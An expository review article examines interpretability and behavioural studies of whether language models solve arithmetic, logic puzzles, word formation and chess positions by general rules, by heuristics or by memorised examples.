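Another type, found only in division, favours a few unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7. For each operation, 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons fitted at least one type. That figure is somewhat generous, because to count, a neuron needed only a 60 percent overlap with one of many possible ranges, remainders and digit patterns.

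Each active neuron slightly raises the scores of certain answers, and the scores add up. Take 47+58 and suppose that four neurons respond, each adding one point to every answer that fits its pattern:

| Pattern of the result | 95 | 102 | 105 | 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 80 and 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Between 100 and 130 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
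| Total | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

No single neuron determines the answer, but only 105 fits all four patterns. If the neurons for "between 100 and 130" and "divisible by 3" fail to respond to this sum, then 85, 95 and 105 tie at two points each, and a slight bias toward smaller numbers is enough to produce a wrong answer.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had patterns that applied to the failed problems, but together those neurons supported the right answer slightly less. The model seems to have had enough heuristics for the problems it failed, but they were too weak or didn't respond when they should have.

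The researchers also switched neurons off. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and lowered it less on other problems. They then chose neurons separately for each problem, according to the patterns it fitted. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off as many random neurons from the same circuit reduced it much less.

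Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The evidence against memorised answers is good, because a neuron that responds to every subtraction with a result between 150 and 180 is very unlikely to come from memorising one training example.

The evidence that the model doesn't use an algorithm is weaker. A neuron can respond to results ending in 5 only if the network has already combined the last digits of the two numbers, or if the neuron combines them itself. The classification shows what each neuron responds to, but not how the network produces that response. A circuit that followed a rule could also contain neurons for ranges and remainders, and switching those off would cause errors on particular sums too.

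Pythia's saved training checkpoints show no sudden change of method like the one in grokking. The heuristics accumulated gradually, and those that lasted to the end of training already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance at the earliest checkpoint examined, after 23,000 of 143,000 updates. The model was poor at arithmetic before that point, and the researchers did not look inside it, so they could have missed an early phase of memorising.

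### A rough size and an exact last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using "features", units that each respond to one recognisable kind of input. They traced how features led to the answer, then tested some of these links by changing the features in the original model.

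The model calculated 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other used a stored fact that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

This method needs no separate step for carrying. It works as long as the rough estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate is off by slightly more, the answer will be wrong by exactly 10. The method scales badly because, for five-digit numbers, the estimate must still be within 5 of a total that may exceed 100,000. A model that adds longer numbers must therefore split them up somehow and pass information between the pieces.

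The stored fact about 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a measurement starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a list of references, it helped predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

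This is strong evidence against recall of whole sums, since the model is unlikely to have stored a separate answer for each of these settings. The model does rely on memory for single-digit sums, as people do in column addition.

When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Internally, it had used the same two-path calculation as before. Models learn to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, and nothing in that training requires a model's explanation to match its calculation. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of whether it follows a rule.

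### Numbers on a spiral

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that nine quantities describe most of what matters about a number a:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)] with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity is the number's size. The other eight are its coordinates on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. C is a matrix that turns the nine quantities into a vector inside the model. Moving around a circle while moving along a line traces a spiral, or helix, which gives the representation its name.

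Adding two numbers then means adding their sizes and their angles. For 47+58, in fractions of a turn:

| Circle repeats every | 47 | 58 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Odd |
| 5 numbers | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0 | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 numbers | 7/10 | 8/10 | 5/10 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 numbers | 47/100 | 58/100 | 5/100 | Ends in 05 |

The circles leave 5 and 105 as possible answers, and the size distinguishes them. The principle is the same as in the networks trained on modular addition, except that these circles suit the decimal system rather than a 113-hour clock.

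To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the helix for the right one. This restored support for the right answer 86 percent as much as inserting the model's own internal state did. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Deleting the helix from the internal state harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole state.

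Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the last token of the prompt. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and later layers turn it into the output token. They suspect that the model combines the angles using the trigonometric identities that Nanda and colleagues described, but they could not isolate that step.

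An experiment suggests that GPT-J needs circles because a line alone is accurate enough for a rough estimate of a sum but not for its last digit. The sizes of the numbers lie almost perfectly on a straight line in the model's internal space, but adding along that line alone gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J itself.

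GPT-J's errors fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 percent were 10 too small and 28 percent were 10 too large. Forgotten carries probably don't explain the answers that were 10 too small, because these were no more common when the last digits required a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the errors arise when the model turns the finished helix into a token, because its scores for possible answers peak at every tenth number. They also found that the scores tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too small than too large.

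### Where the three accounts conflict

In all three accounts, the network combines information about size with information about last digits or remainders, and no component stores the finished sum. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 could get its input from the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, and a neuron that responds to a range of results could get its input from the size information. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a similar idea in GPT-J. When they replaced the inputs of its most important neurons with values calculated from the helix, the model kept about three quarters of its performance.

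The helix for the answer explains addition less well in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the Llama model probably uses other methods as well. Nikankin and colleagues worked mostly on a closely related Llama model, so the two groups may be describing somewhat different mechanisms. The Anthropic researchers also found features that respond to numbers beginning with particular digits, such as 95, and circles do not describe these features well. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, from 2026, still treats a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

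Whether the helix counts as a rule depends on the range of numbers it covers. For numbers below 100, it is a single procedure that covers all 10,000 sums, though GPT-J carries it out unreliably. But GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, so we can't assume the procedure extends to larger numbers. Accuracy also depends heavily on the test. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of sums right on this test, but only 23 percent on the one by Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300 and gave no instruction before the sum.

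These models also read a number such as 47 as one token, which makes column addition an unlikely method. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with one token per digit might work differently. Quirke and Barez (*Understanding Addition In Transformers*, 2023) found that a one-layer transformer trained to add long numbers handled the digit positions in parallel and used different algorithms for different positions. This is closer to column addition, but it doesn't repeat one procedure for every column. Using different algorithms for different positions resembles the separate lists of cases that could explain some of the holes left by removed sums.

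### Removing weights that few examples use

These studies examine how models compute particular sums. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) investigates the broader question of whether arithmetic and recitation depend on the same kind of weights.

The method uses the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian describes in influence functions. For a memorised passage, the loss curves sharply along certain directions in the weights, because a small change along them spoils the recitation. But each passage has its own directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 50 for a single passage and 0 for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. Their average curvatures are 0.05 and 1. Averaging over a lot of text therefore makes the loss look almost flat along the directions used for recitation, and more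 curved along those that many examples share.

Here too the researchers needed an approximation, and theirs treats each weight matrix as a sum of components. Each component reads one direction v of the matrix's input x and writes to one direction u of its output:

average curvature ≈ average of (x·v)² × average of (g·u)²

Here g measures how the loss responds to changes in the output. A component has low curvature if its input direction is rarely active or if its output rarely affects the loss. The researchers estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens. In three late layers of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, they kept the components with the highest curvature, which made up 60 percent of the total in the edited matrices, and set the rest to zero.

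The edit nearly eliminated recitation. Before it, the model could continue almost all of a set of memorised training passages word for word for 48 tokens. Afterwards, it could do so for 3.4 percent. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
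| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit harmed mathematics more than factual recall, and it seems to have affected calculation in particular. In one school problem about sheep, the edited model's solution matched the original model's word for word until the last sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, accuracy fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent in mathematics but stayed at about 26 percent in computer science.

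This is the best internal evidence that arithmetic relies on weights resembling those used for memory. It does not show that the model had memorised sums, because the edit removes weights that matter for only a small part of the text, whatever their function. If the model needed a perfect addition rule for only one token in 1,000, the rule's average curvature would be a thousandth of its curvature on sums, and the edit might remove it along with the memorised passages. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the directions the edit removes could contain precise mechanisms such as the helix.

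The results for facts support this caution. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78 percent. Both kinds are memorised, so an ability that survives the edit doesn't necessarily depend on reasoning. The model kept two thirds of its accuracy on arithmetic, which suggests that it doesn't store sums the way it stores long passages, but it could also have kept the most common sums for the same reason that it kept the most common facts.

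Exactness may matter too. A slight disturbance can change 260 to 220, but it often leaves the answer to a yes-or-no question unchanged. In one of Merullo and colleagues' examples of improved logic, a problem whose answer must be true or false, the edited model misread the expression and also evaluated part of it wrongly, but the two mistakes happened to produce the right answer. High scores on such tasks therefore don't guarantee that the edit left the model's reasoning intact.

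A useful next step would be to estimate the curvature again on text full of varied sums. The directions the model uses for addition should now have high average curvature if it uses a shared method, but stay nearly flat if it uses a separate trace for each sum.

### Why the middle digits of a product are hard

Multiplication shows more clearly what happens when simple heuristics no longer work. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits without writing any steps. The models got the first and last digits of the product right more than 95 percent of the time. On the longer problems, accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10 percent, no better than guessing.

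In 48 × 39 = 1,872, the last digit depends only on 8 × 9 = 72. The first digit is fairly easy to guess, because the estimate 40 × 30 = 1,200 starts with the same digit. But the 7 in the tens place depends on 8 × 3 = 24, 4 × 9 = 36 and the 7 carried from 72. Adding the last digits of 24 and 36 to the carried 7 gives 4 + 6 + 7 = 17, so the tens digit is 7. In longer problems, a middle digit depends on even more products and carries.

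Deng and colleagues measure how good such shortcuts are by setting some of the input digits to zero and checking how often the product still has the right digit in a chosen position. When only a few input digits are left, the outer positions are much easier to predict than the middle ones, and the models' accuracy follows the same pattern. The researchers conclude that models first learn shortcuts that use few digits, and add more complicated ones only when necessary.

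The pattern alone would not rule out an algorithm, since a person who multiplies carelessly also makes more mistakes in the middle columns. The very low accuracy there is stronger evidence against one, because a mostly correct procedure should do better than chance. The pattern persisted as the training set grew from 6,480 to 64,800 examples, but the researchers used default training settings, so a longer or better-tuned run might have done better.

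Writing out steps helped a great deal. In what appear to be two-digit problems, accuracy was 73.1 percent without steps and 86.3 percent with the standard school method. The best results came from Egyptian multiplication, which replaces most of the work with doubling. To multiply 48 by 39, one doubles 48 repeatedly and adds the multiples for 1, 2, 4 and 32:

48 + 96 + 192 + 1,536 = 1,872

The Egyptian method reached 98.3 percent accuracy. Deng and colleagues think accuracy improved because each step depends on fewer possibilities than the whole product does. The method also used the most steps, eight compared with three for the school method, so the extra computation may have helped too. But repeated addition also took three steps and reached 91.3 percent, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

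A model can learn to multiply without writing out the steps. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which the smallest GPT-2 learned to multiply nine-digit numbers this way. The training data included the written steps at first, and the researchers gradually removed them so that the model had to do more of the work internally. A small transformer can therefore do long multiplication, even though ordinary training on questions and answers often fails to teach it.

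A likely reason is that partial progress on a middle digit barely lowers the loss. In 48 × 39, a model that computes 8 × 3 and the carry from 8 × 9, but not 4 × 9, still can't reliably predict the tens digit, so gradient descent has little signal to follow. When the training data includes written steps, predicting each partial result correctly lowers the loss. Training on answers alone can therefore leave a model with shortcuts even when its architecture could support a general procedure.

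## Logic puzzles and word formation

Arithmetic may be a special case, because its rules are exact and text is full of small numbers. Logic puzzles also have exact rules, but their answers are much less likely to appear in ordinary text. Turning adjectives into nouns is a different kind of test, because only some adjectives follow a rule.

### Knights and knaves

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, give an example with two people. Oliver says he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is one, which means they are the same kind. If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is also a knight. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so the two differ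 and Oliver is again a knight. Oliver is therefore telling the truth, and Jacob is a knave.

If Oliver instead says that both of them are knights, the same reasoning shows that he is a knight, but now Jacob is one too. A model that had memorised the answer to the original puzzle would get this version wrong.

Xie and colleagues used a program to generate puzzles, solve them and make such changes. An eight-person puzzle has 2⁸ = 256 possible answers, so guessing succeeds 0.4 percent of the time. There are about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles of the kind they used, far too many to memorise.

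Their memorisation score combines success on a set of puzzles with failure on slightly altered versions:

score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after the change)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.30.

A model that reasons unreliably would also get a positive score. If it solves any puzzle, original or altered, with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its score is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. After fine-tuning, the scores on eight-person training puzzles were about 0.5, so unreliable reasoning alone can't explain them.

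Changing the names or the order of statements reduced accuracy less than changing what someone said. We would expect this from a model that recalls the answer to a similar puzzle, because new names and reordering leave the solution the same. The models did worst when knights became the liars, getting almost no answers right. This failure probably has little to do with memorising particular puzzles, since a model that ignored the new definition and reasoned perfectly from the old one would also fail.

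### Memorisation and generalisation rise together

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B for 50 epochs and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for five. They usually used 1,000 training puzzles that all had the same number of people, and they trained some models on answers without reasoning.

As training continued, accuracy rose on both the training puzzles and new ones. The memorisation score also rose, even though the model could still solve a growing share of its solved training puzzles after they were changed. Both can happen because the score also depends on accuracy. Suppose a model at first solves 30 percent of its training puzzles, and can still solve a fifth of those after they are changed. Later it solves 90 percent, and can still solve half of those after a change. Its memorisation score rises from 0.24 to 0.45, while the share of puzzles it solves in both forms rises from 6 to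 45 percent. Memorisation and generalisation therefore rose together, though this doesn't show that one caused the other.

Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers of people. The clearest results came from training on eight-person puzzles. Models trained on 10,000 of them did much better at nearly every puzzle size than models trained on 1,000. GPT-4o-mini, trained only on answers, solved 52 percent of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. Llama3-8B, trained only on eight-person puzzles, solved 87 percent of three-person ones.

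Here the larger training set raised accuracy, the opposite of the decline in Manchester, although both experiments compared training sets of different sizes with a limit on epochs. The larger set also meant ten times as many updates, so the gain may not come entirely from the greater variety of puzzles. But Llama3-8B got worse, especially on two-person puzzles, when it trained for too long on the 10,000 puzzles. Xie and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the harder ones.

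Some of Xie and colleagues' other evidence for reasoning is weaker. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong. They suggest that it learned from the parts of each answer that were still right. But they chose the number of people to mislabel at random, from one to all of them, so more than half of the labels were wrong on average. The model may instead have learned how to present an answer, since before fine-tuning it solved almost no three-person puzzles, although guessing would have solved one in eight. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers were wrong, but it did when at most half were wrong.

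Xie and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell true statements about a puzzle from false ones, using Llama3-8B's internal activity. The classifier was almost perfect in the middle layers, but they tested it on the same 400 statements they had used to fit it, and with thousands of inputs it could fit that many fairly easily. The comparison with the original model is more informative, because the classifier did worse there, usually scoring below 90 percent.

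No model solved every new puzzle, and Xie and colleagues leave open whether the models had learned shortcuts that work only on some puzzles, which would be heuristics in the sense used here. But the models' accuracy on unseen puzzles was too high for recall of whole puzzles to be the main explanation.

Later models do much better. In *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a different group trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding correct answers, using fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. The table shows the share of puzzles solved:

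| Model | 2 people | 5 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before this training | 49% | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after this training | 99% | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 32% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 78% | 83% |
| o3-mini-high | 99% | 95% | 83% |

None of the training problems had eight people, so the rise in accuracy from 1 to 67 percent on eight-person puzzles is good evidence that the model learned a method that works beyond the training problems. Accuracy still falls as puzzles grow, so the method is imperfect.

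### Turning adjectives into nouns

English commonly turns adjectives into nouns by adding -ity, as in "available" and "availability", or -ness, as in "selfish" and "selfishness". Adjectives in -ish nearly always take -ness, and those in -able usually take -ity. Adjectives in -ive and -ous vary. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, used this variation to compare two explanations of how GPT-J forms new words.

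Hofmann and colleagues fitted two simpler models to pairs of adjectives and nouns from the Pile, GPT-J's training data. The rule model finds patterns in these pairs and scores each pattern's reliability by how often it holds and how many words support it. For a new adjective, it applies the most reliable rule that fits. An earlier version of the paper (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of such rules, including "use -ness after -ed, -ing, -ish or -less".

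The example model stores all the pairs and extracts no rules. It adds up how similar the new adjective is to the stored adjectives that take -ity, does the same for -ness, and chooses the ending with the higher total. Both models can count each stored word once or every time it occurs in the text.

The rule model and the example model can predict different nouns for the made-up adjective "pepulative". The rule model predicts "pepulativity" because -ity is the most reliable ending after -tive. The example model is strongly influenced by "manipulative", and its prediction depends on how it counts words. "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so if the model counts every occurrence, it predicts "pepulativeness". If it counts each word once, the many other similar adjectives that take -ity outweigh "manipulative", and it predicts "pepulativity".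 GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness".

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 made-up adjectives for each of four endings, using 12 different prompts. None of the adjectives or the nouns formed from them occurs in the Pile. The table shows how often each model agreed with GPT-J:

| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Examples, each word once | Examples, every occurrence |
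|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

For the regular endings, the rule and example models made identical predictions, so these cases can't distinguish them. For the variable endings, the example model that counts every occurrence fitted GPT-J best, but only by a small margin. For -ive, its lead over the better rule model was about one word in 50 and was not statistically significant. For -ous, the lead was significant, but even the best model agreed with GPT-J on only 70 percent of the words, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A better rule model might close the gap.

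### Word frequency in models and people

The regular endings are a more important case, since GPT-J might form those nouns by rule and use examples only for the variable ones. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues chose adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile, and measured how much more probability GPT-J assigned to that noun than to the missing one. In classical theories of grammar, speakers don't store words formed by a regular rule, so frequency should make no difference.

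For all ten adjective endings tested and with every prompt, GPT-J preferred the existing noun more strongly when it occurred more than 100 times than when it occurred at most ten times. The effect was smallest for the most regular endings. An example model would predict this too, because remembering a particular noun adds little when similar words all take the same ending. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule.

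This goes further than the evidence. The frequency effect shows that GPT-J has stored information about individual nouns, as we'd expect of a model trained to predict text. But a model could store known words and still use a rule for new ones, a possibility Hofmann and colleagues mention in their introduction. Like the effect of number frequency, this effect doesn't show how the model handles unfamiliar cases. Only the made-up words test that directly, and the results for regular endings fit both explanations.

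People also seem to form these nouns from similar examples. But they seem to consider how many different words follow a pattern, while GPT-J gives extra weight to words that occur often. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers to choose between the nouns for the same made-up adjectives. The example model that counts each word once matched the majority choices best, agreeing on 76 percent of the -ive adjectives and 64 percent of the -ous adjectives. GPT-J agreed on 63 and 50 percent.

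GPT-4 matched people even less often, at 44 and 40 percent. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that larger models may depend more on word frequency. But with only 50 words per ending, neither figure is clearly different from chance. The researchers also had to prompt GPT-4 to choose, because they couldn't measure its probabilities.

These results provide little evidence about whether models can follow an exact rule, because there is none for -ive and -ous. Comparing a new word with similar ones is a sensible method, and people appear to use it too. The choice between "a" and "an" does follow a clear rule based on the next sound. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested three models with artificial tokens that had never appeared in their training data. Changing only the part of a token's internal representation that carries this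 sound information strongly shifted the models' choice of article. The models could not have memorised an article for these tokens, so they must have generalised from the sound.

### Learning from weights and from the prompt

The same kind of network can also generalise differently depending on where it gets its information. In the leave-out test by Chan and colleagues, small transformers followed the relevant feature for items learned in training, but relied on similarity for items in the prompt. Suppose red circles and red squares are called "dax" and blue squares are called "wug". A network that had learned these names in training would call a blue circle a "wug", because colour determines the name. If the examples were in the prompt instead, it would choose the two names about equally often, because a blue circle resembles a red circle in shape and a blue square in colour.

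Making these networks larger did not change how they used the prompt, but training them on prompts that required a rule did. So the training data matters, as well as the source of the information. Chan and colleagues suggest that large language models learn to use rules from prompts because natural language has many rule-like patterns.

GPT-J's made-up nouns also depended on information in its weights, but stored examples explained them slightly better than rules did. This is consistent with the result with shapes and colours, because one feature determined every name in that task, while no single feature determines the noun for an adjective ending in -ive. Whether a network generalises by rule evidently also depends on the task.

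In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) later tested a much larger model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and found that it could use information better when given it in a prompt than when fine-tuned on it. In one experiment, the model learned descriptions of fictional celebrities and then had to name the person from the description. It got almost none right after fine-tuning on sentences that always put the name first, but was nearly perfect when the same sentences were in its prompt.

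The difference was smaller in other tests. After fine-tuning, the model correctly reversed some facts that belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge, perhaps because it could also infer the answer from related facts. The model did poorly with both methods when it had seen only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest.

Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with a made-up procedure similar to differentiation. The model saw some combinations of the procedure's rules and had to apply other combinations. Examples in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few of them. For the Manchester experiment, this means that poor results after fine-tuning may understate what a model can do with the same examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning improved greatly when Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw conclusions from the training data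 and added those conclusions to the data. In this case, more data helped because it contained connections missing from the original data.

More training can also make models rely less on the prompt. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports that language models made to memorise more information can start to answer from their weights instead of the prompt.

Even late in pretraining, a model can switch abruptly between solving a task and copying a pattern. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of Olmo 3 on prompts whose example answers form a misleading sequence. For example, a prompt might give three sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then ask for 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, while one that does the subtraction answers 8.

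On this type of test, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 82 percent after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable. Each interval added only about 1 percent more training data. The larger model solved the task more often than the seven-billion-parameter one, but its scores still swung. Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shallow patterns compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data can determine which the model uses. They haven't established this, but the swings are large enough to make a test of a single saved version unreliable. Testing only the version saved at 2.19 trillion tokens would have suggested that the model couldn't subtract.

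## Step-by-step reasoning and problems with no known answer

Most of the evidence for retrieval comes from models that answer immediately, as the Manchester group's model did. Current models usually write a chain of thought first, often thousands of tokens long. This changes the question, because a model can recall every step from training and still combine them in a sequence that never appeared there.

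### Multiplying 42 by 57 both ways

A model that answers 42 × 57 immediately may have stored the product, one of 8,100 for pairs of two-digit numbers. Or it may combine heuristics. The product is close to 40 × 60 = 2,400, ends in 4 because 2 × 7 = 14, and is divisible by 3 because 42 is. The only number between 2,370 and 2,420 that ends in 4 and is divisible by 3 is 2,394.

A model that writes out the school method needs five short steps:

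| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 7 × 2 = 14 | Write 4, carry 1 |
| 7 × 4 + 1 = 29 | First row: 294 |
| 5 × 2 = 10 | Write 0, carry 1 |
| 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 | Second row: 210, or 2,100 after the shift |
| 294 + 2,100 | 2,394 |

Each step of long multiplication needs only the 100 products of two digits and column addition, which has 200 cases counting carries. These 300 facts are enough to multiply numbers of any length if the model applies them in the right order. A model that always did so would be following a rule, even if it recalled the result of each step from memory. Writing out the steps also gives the network more computation, because it runs again for each token and can use its earlier results.

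Two-digit multiplication always follows the same order of steps, so a model can learn that order from worked examples. It is harder to find a useful order of steps for a problem that no worked example covers.

### Multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, argued that models solve such problems by matching fragments of calculations they have seen. They drew each calculation as a graph, with arrows from each number to the results computed from it. In 7 × 49, multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which gives the digit 3 and a carry of 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carry gives 34, and joining 34 and 3 gives 343. The graph's depth is the number of arrows on the longest path from an input to the answer, which here is four (9 → 63 → 6 → 34 → 343).

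In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit multiplications right. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. A 60-epoch run, which cost $50,000, showed no grokking, in which a model begins to generalize long after it has fit its training data. Training on written steps did not fix the failure on larger problems either, although Hu and colleagues later had more success with longer sums by training on explicit rules.

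The fragments of a calculation occurred more often in the training data when the model got the answer right. Part of this association may come from the method, because the researchers took the fragments from the steps the model wrote. If the model wrote 7 × 9 = 62, that fragment could not match any correct training solution. Wrong answers would then have rarer fragments even if the model were following a rule but making slips.

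When a model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers in one test, 82.3 percent of its correct answers followed written steps that contained an error. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised products from pretraining. It could also have computed the answers internally, since there are 810,000 such products and few are likely to be common on the web. Either way, those answers did not depend entirely on the written steps. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell similarly warns that written reasoning, though it makes models more accurate, doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside them.

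Errors also compound with depth, just as they do over the columns of a long sum. Dziri and colleagues supposed that each step goes wrong with probability ε, and allowed for a chance of at most c, at each step, of getting back on track after an error. After many steps, the probability of being right is at most

c / (c + ε)

They assumed that c is very small, because a calculation that continues from a wrong number rarely ends up right by luck. With ε at 1 percent and c at 0.01 percent, the limit is about 1 percent. But a model that rereads its work and corrects mistakes has a much larger c. If c is 9 percent and ε is still 1 percent, the limit rises to 90 percent. The argument therefore applies to models that never check their work, and much less to models trained to do so.

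### Arithmetic with long reasoning

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison, first released in October 2025, of eight leading models on calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The score is roughly the share of those digits that a model gets right before its first error. Models with little or no reasoning did very well on addition, but none scored above 60 percent, or about nine correct digits, on multiplication. Scores improved only when models reasoned at length, which took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

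These numbers are consistent with a model working through a procedure. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method takes 225 single-digit products, so 5,000 tokens would allow about 22 tokens per product. There are about 8 × 10²⁹ such pairs, far too many for any model to store. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, but could not check whether commercial systems used them anyway. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may need fewer tokens.

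How a model represents numbers may explain part of the gap between addition and multiplication. If numbers are positions on circles, as in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. Kreitner and colleagues point out that no similarly simple operation multiplies them. When they encoded each number as one token containing its binary digits, small language models learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly without long reasoning, so poor direct multiplication is not a fixed limit of such networks.

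### Chess positions that nobody plays

The rules of chess are the same in every position, but some positions are far more familiar than others. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) used this to vary familiarity without access to the models' training data.

They tested models on 1,500 chess positions, split equally into familiar, intermediate and rare ones. Each familiar position occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. They generated the intermediate positions by playing ten random moves for each side from the starting position, and discarded any found in the database. They generated the rare positions by placing the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

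Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The chess program Stockfish then measured how much the move cost the player, in hundredths of a pawn, up to a maximum of 1,000. The table shows the share of legal moves and the average cost of those moves:

| Model | Legal, familiar | Legal, intermediate | Legal, rare | Cost, familiar | Cost, intermediate | Cost, rare |
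|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 18% | 4% | 54 | 394 | 749 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 72% | 32% | 36 | 325 | 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97% | 79% | 35% | 26 | 292 | 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 88% | 9 | 70 | 186 |

On rare positions, the models in the first three rows did no better than a program that picks legal moves at random, even when the researchers ignored the illegal moves. Newer models had the same weakness when they answered with little or no reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2 percent of familiar positions and 52 percent of rare ones. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 2 to 72 percent, partly because a length limit cut off many of its answers.

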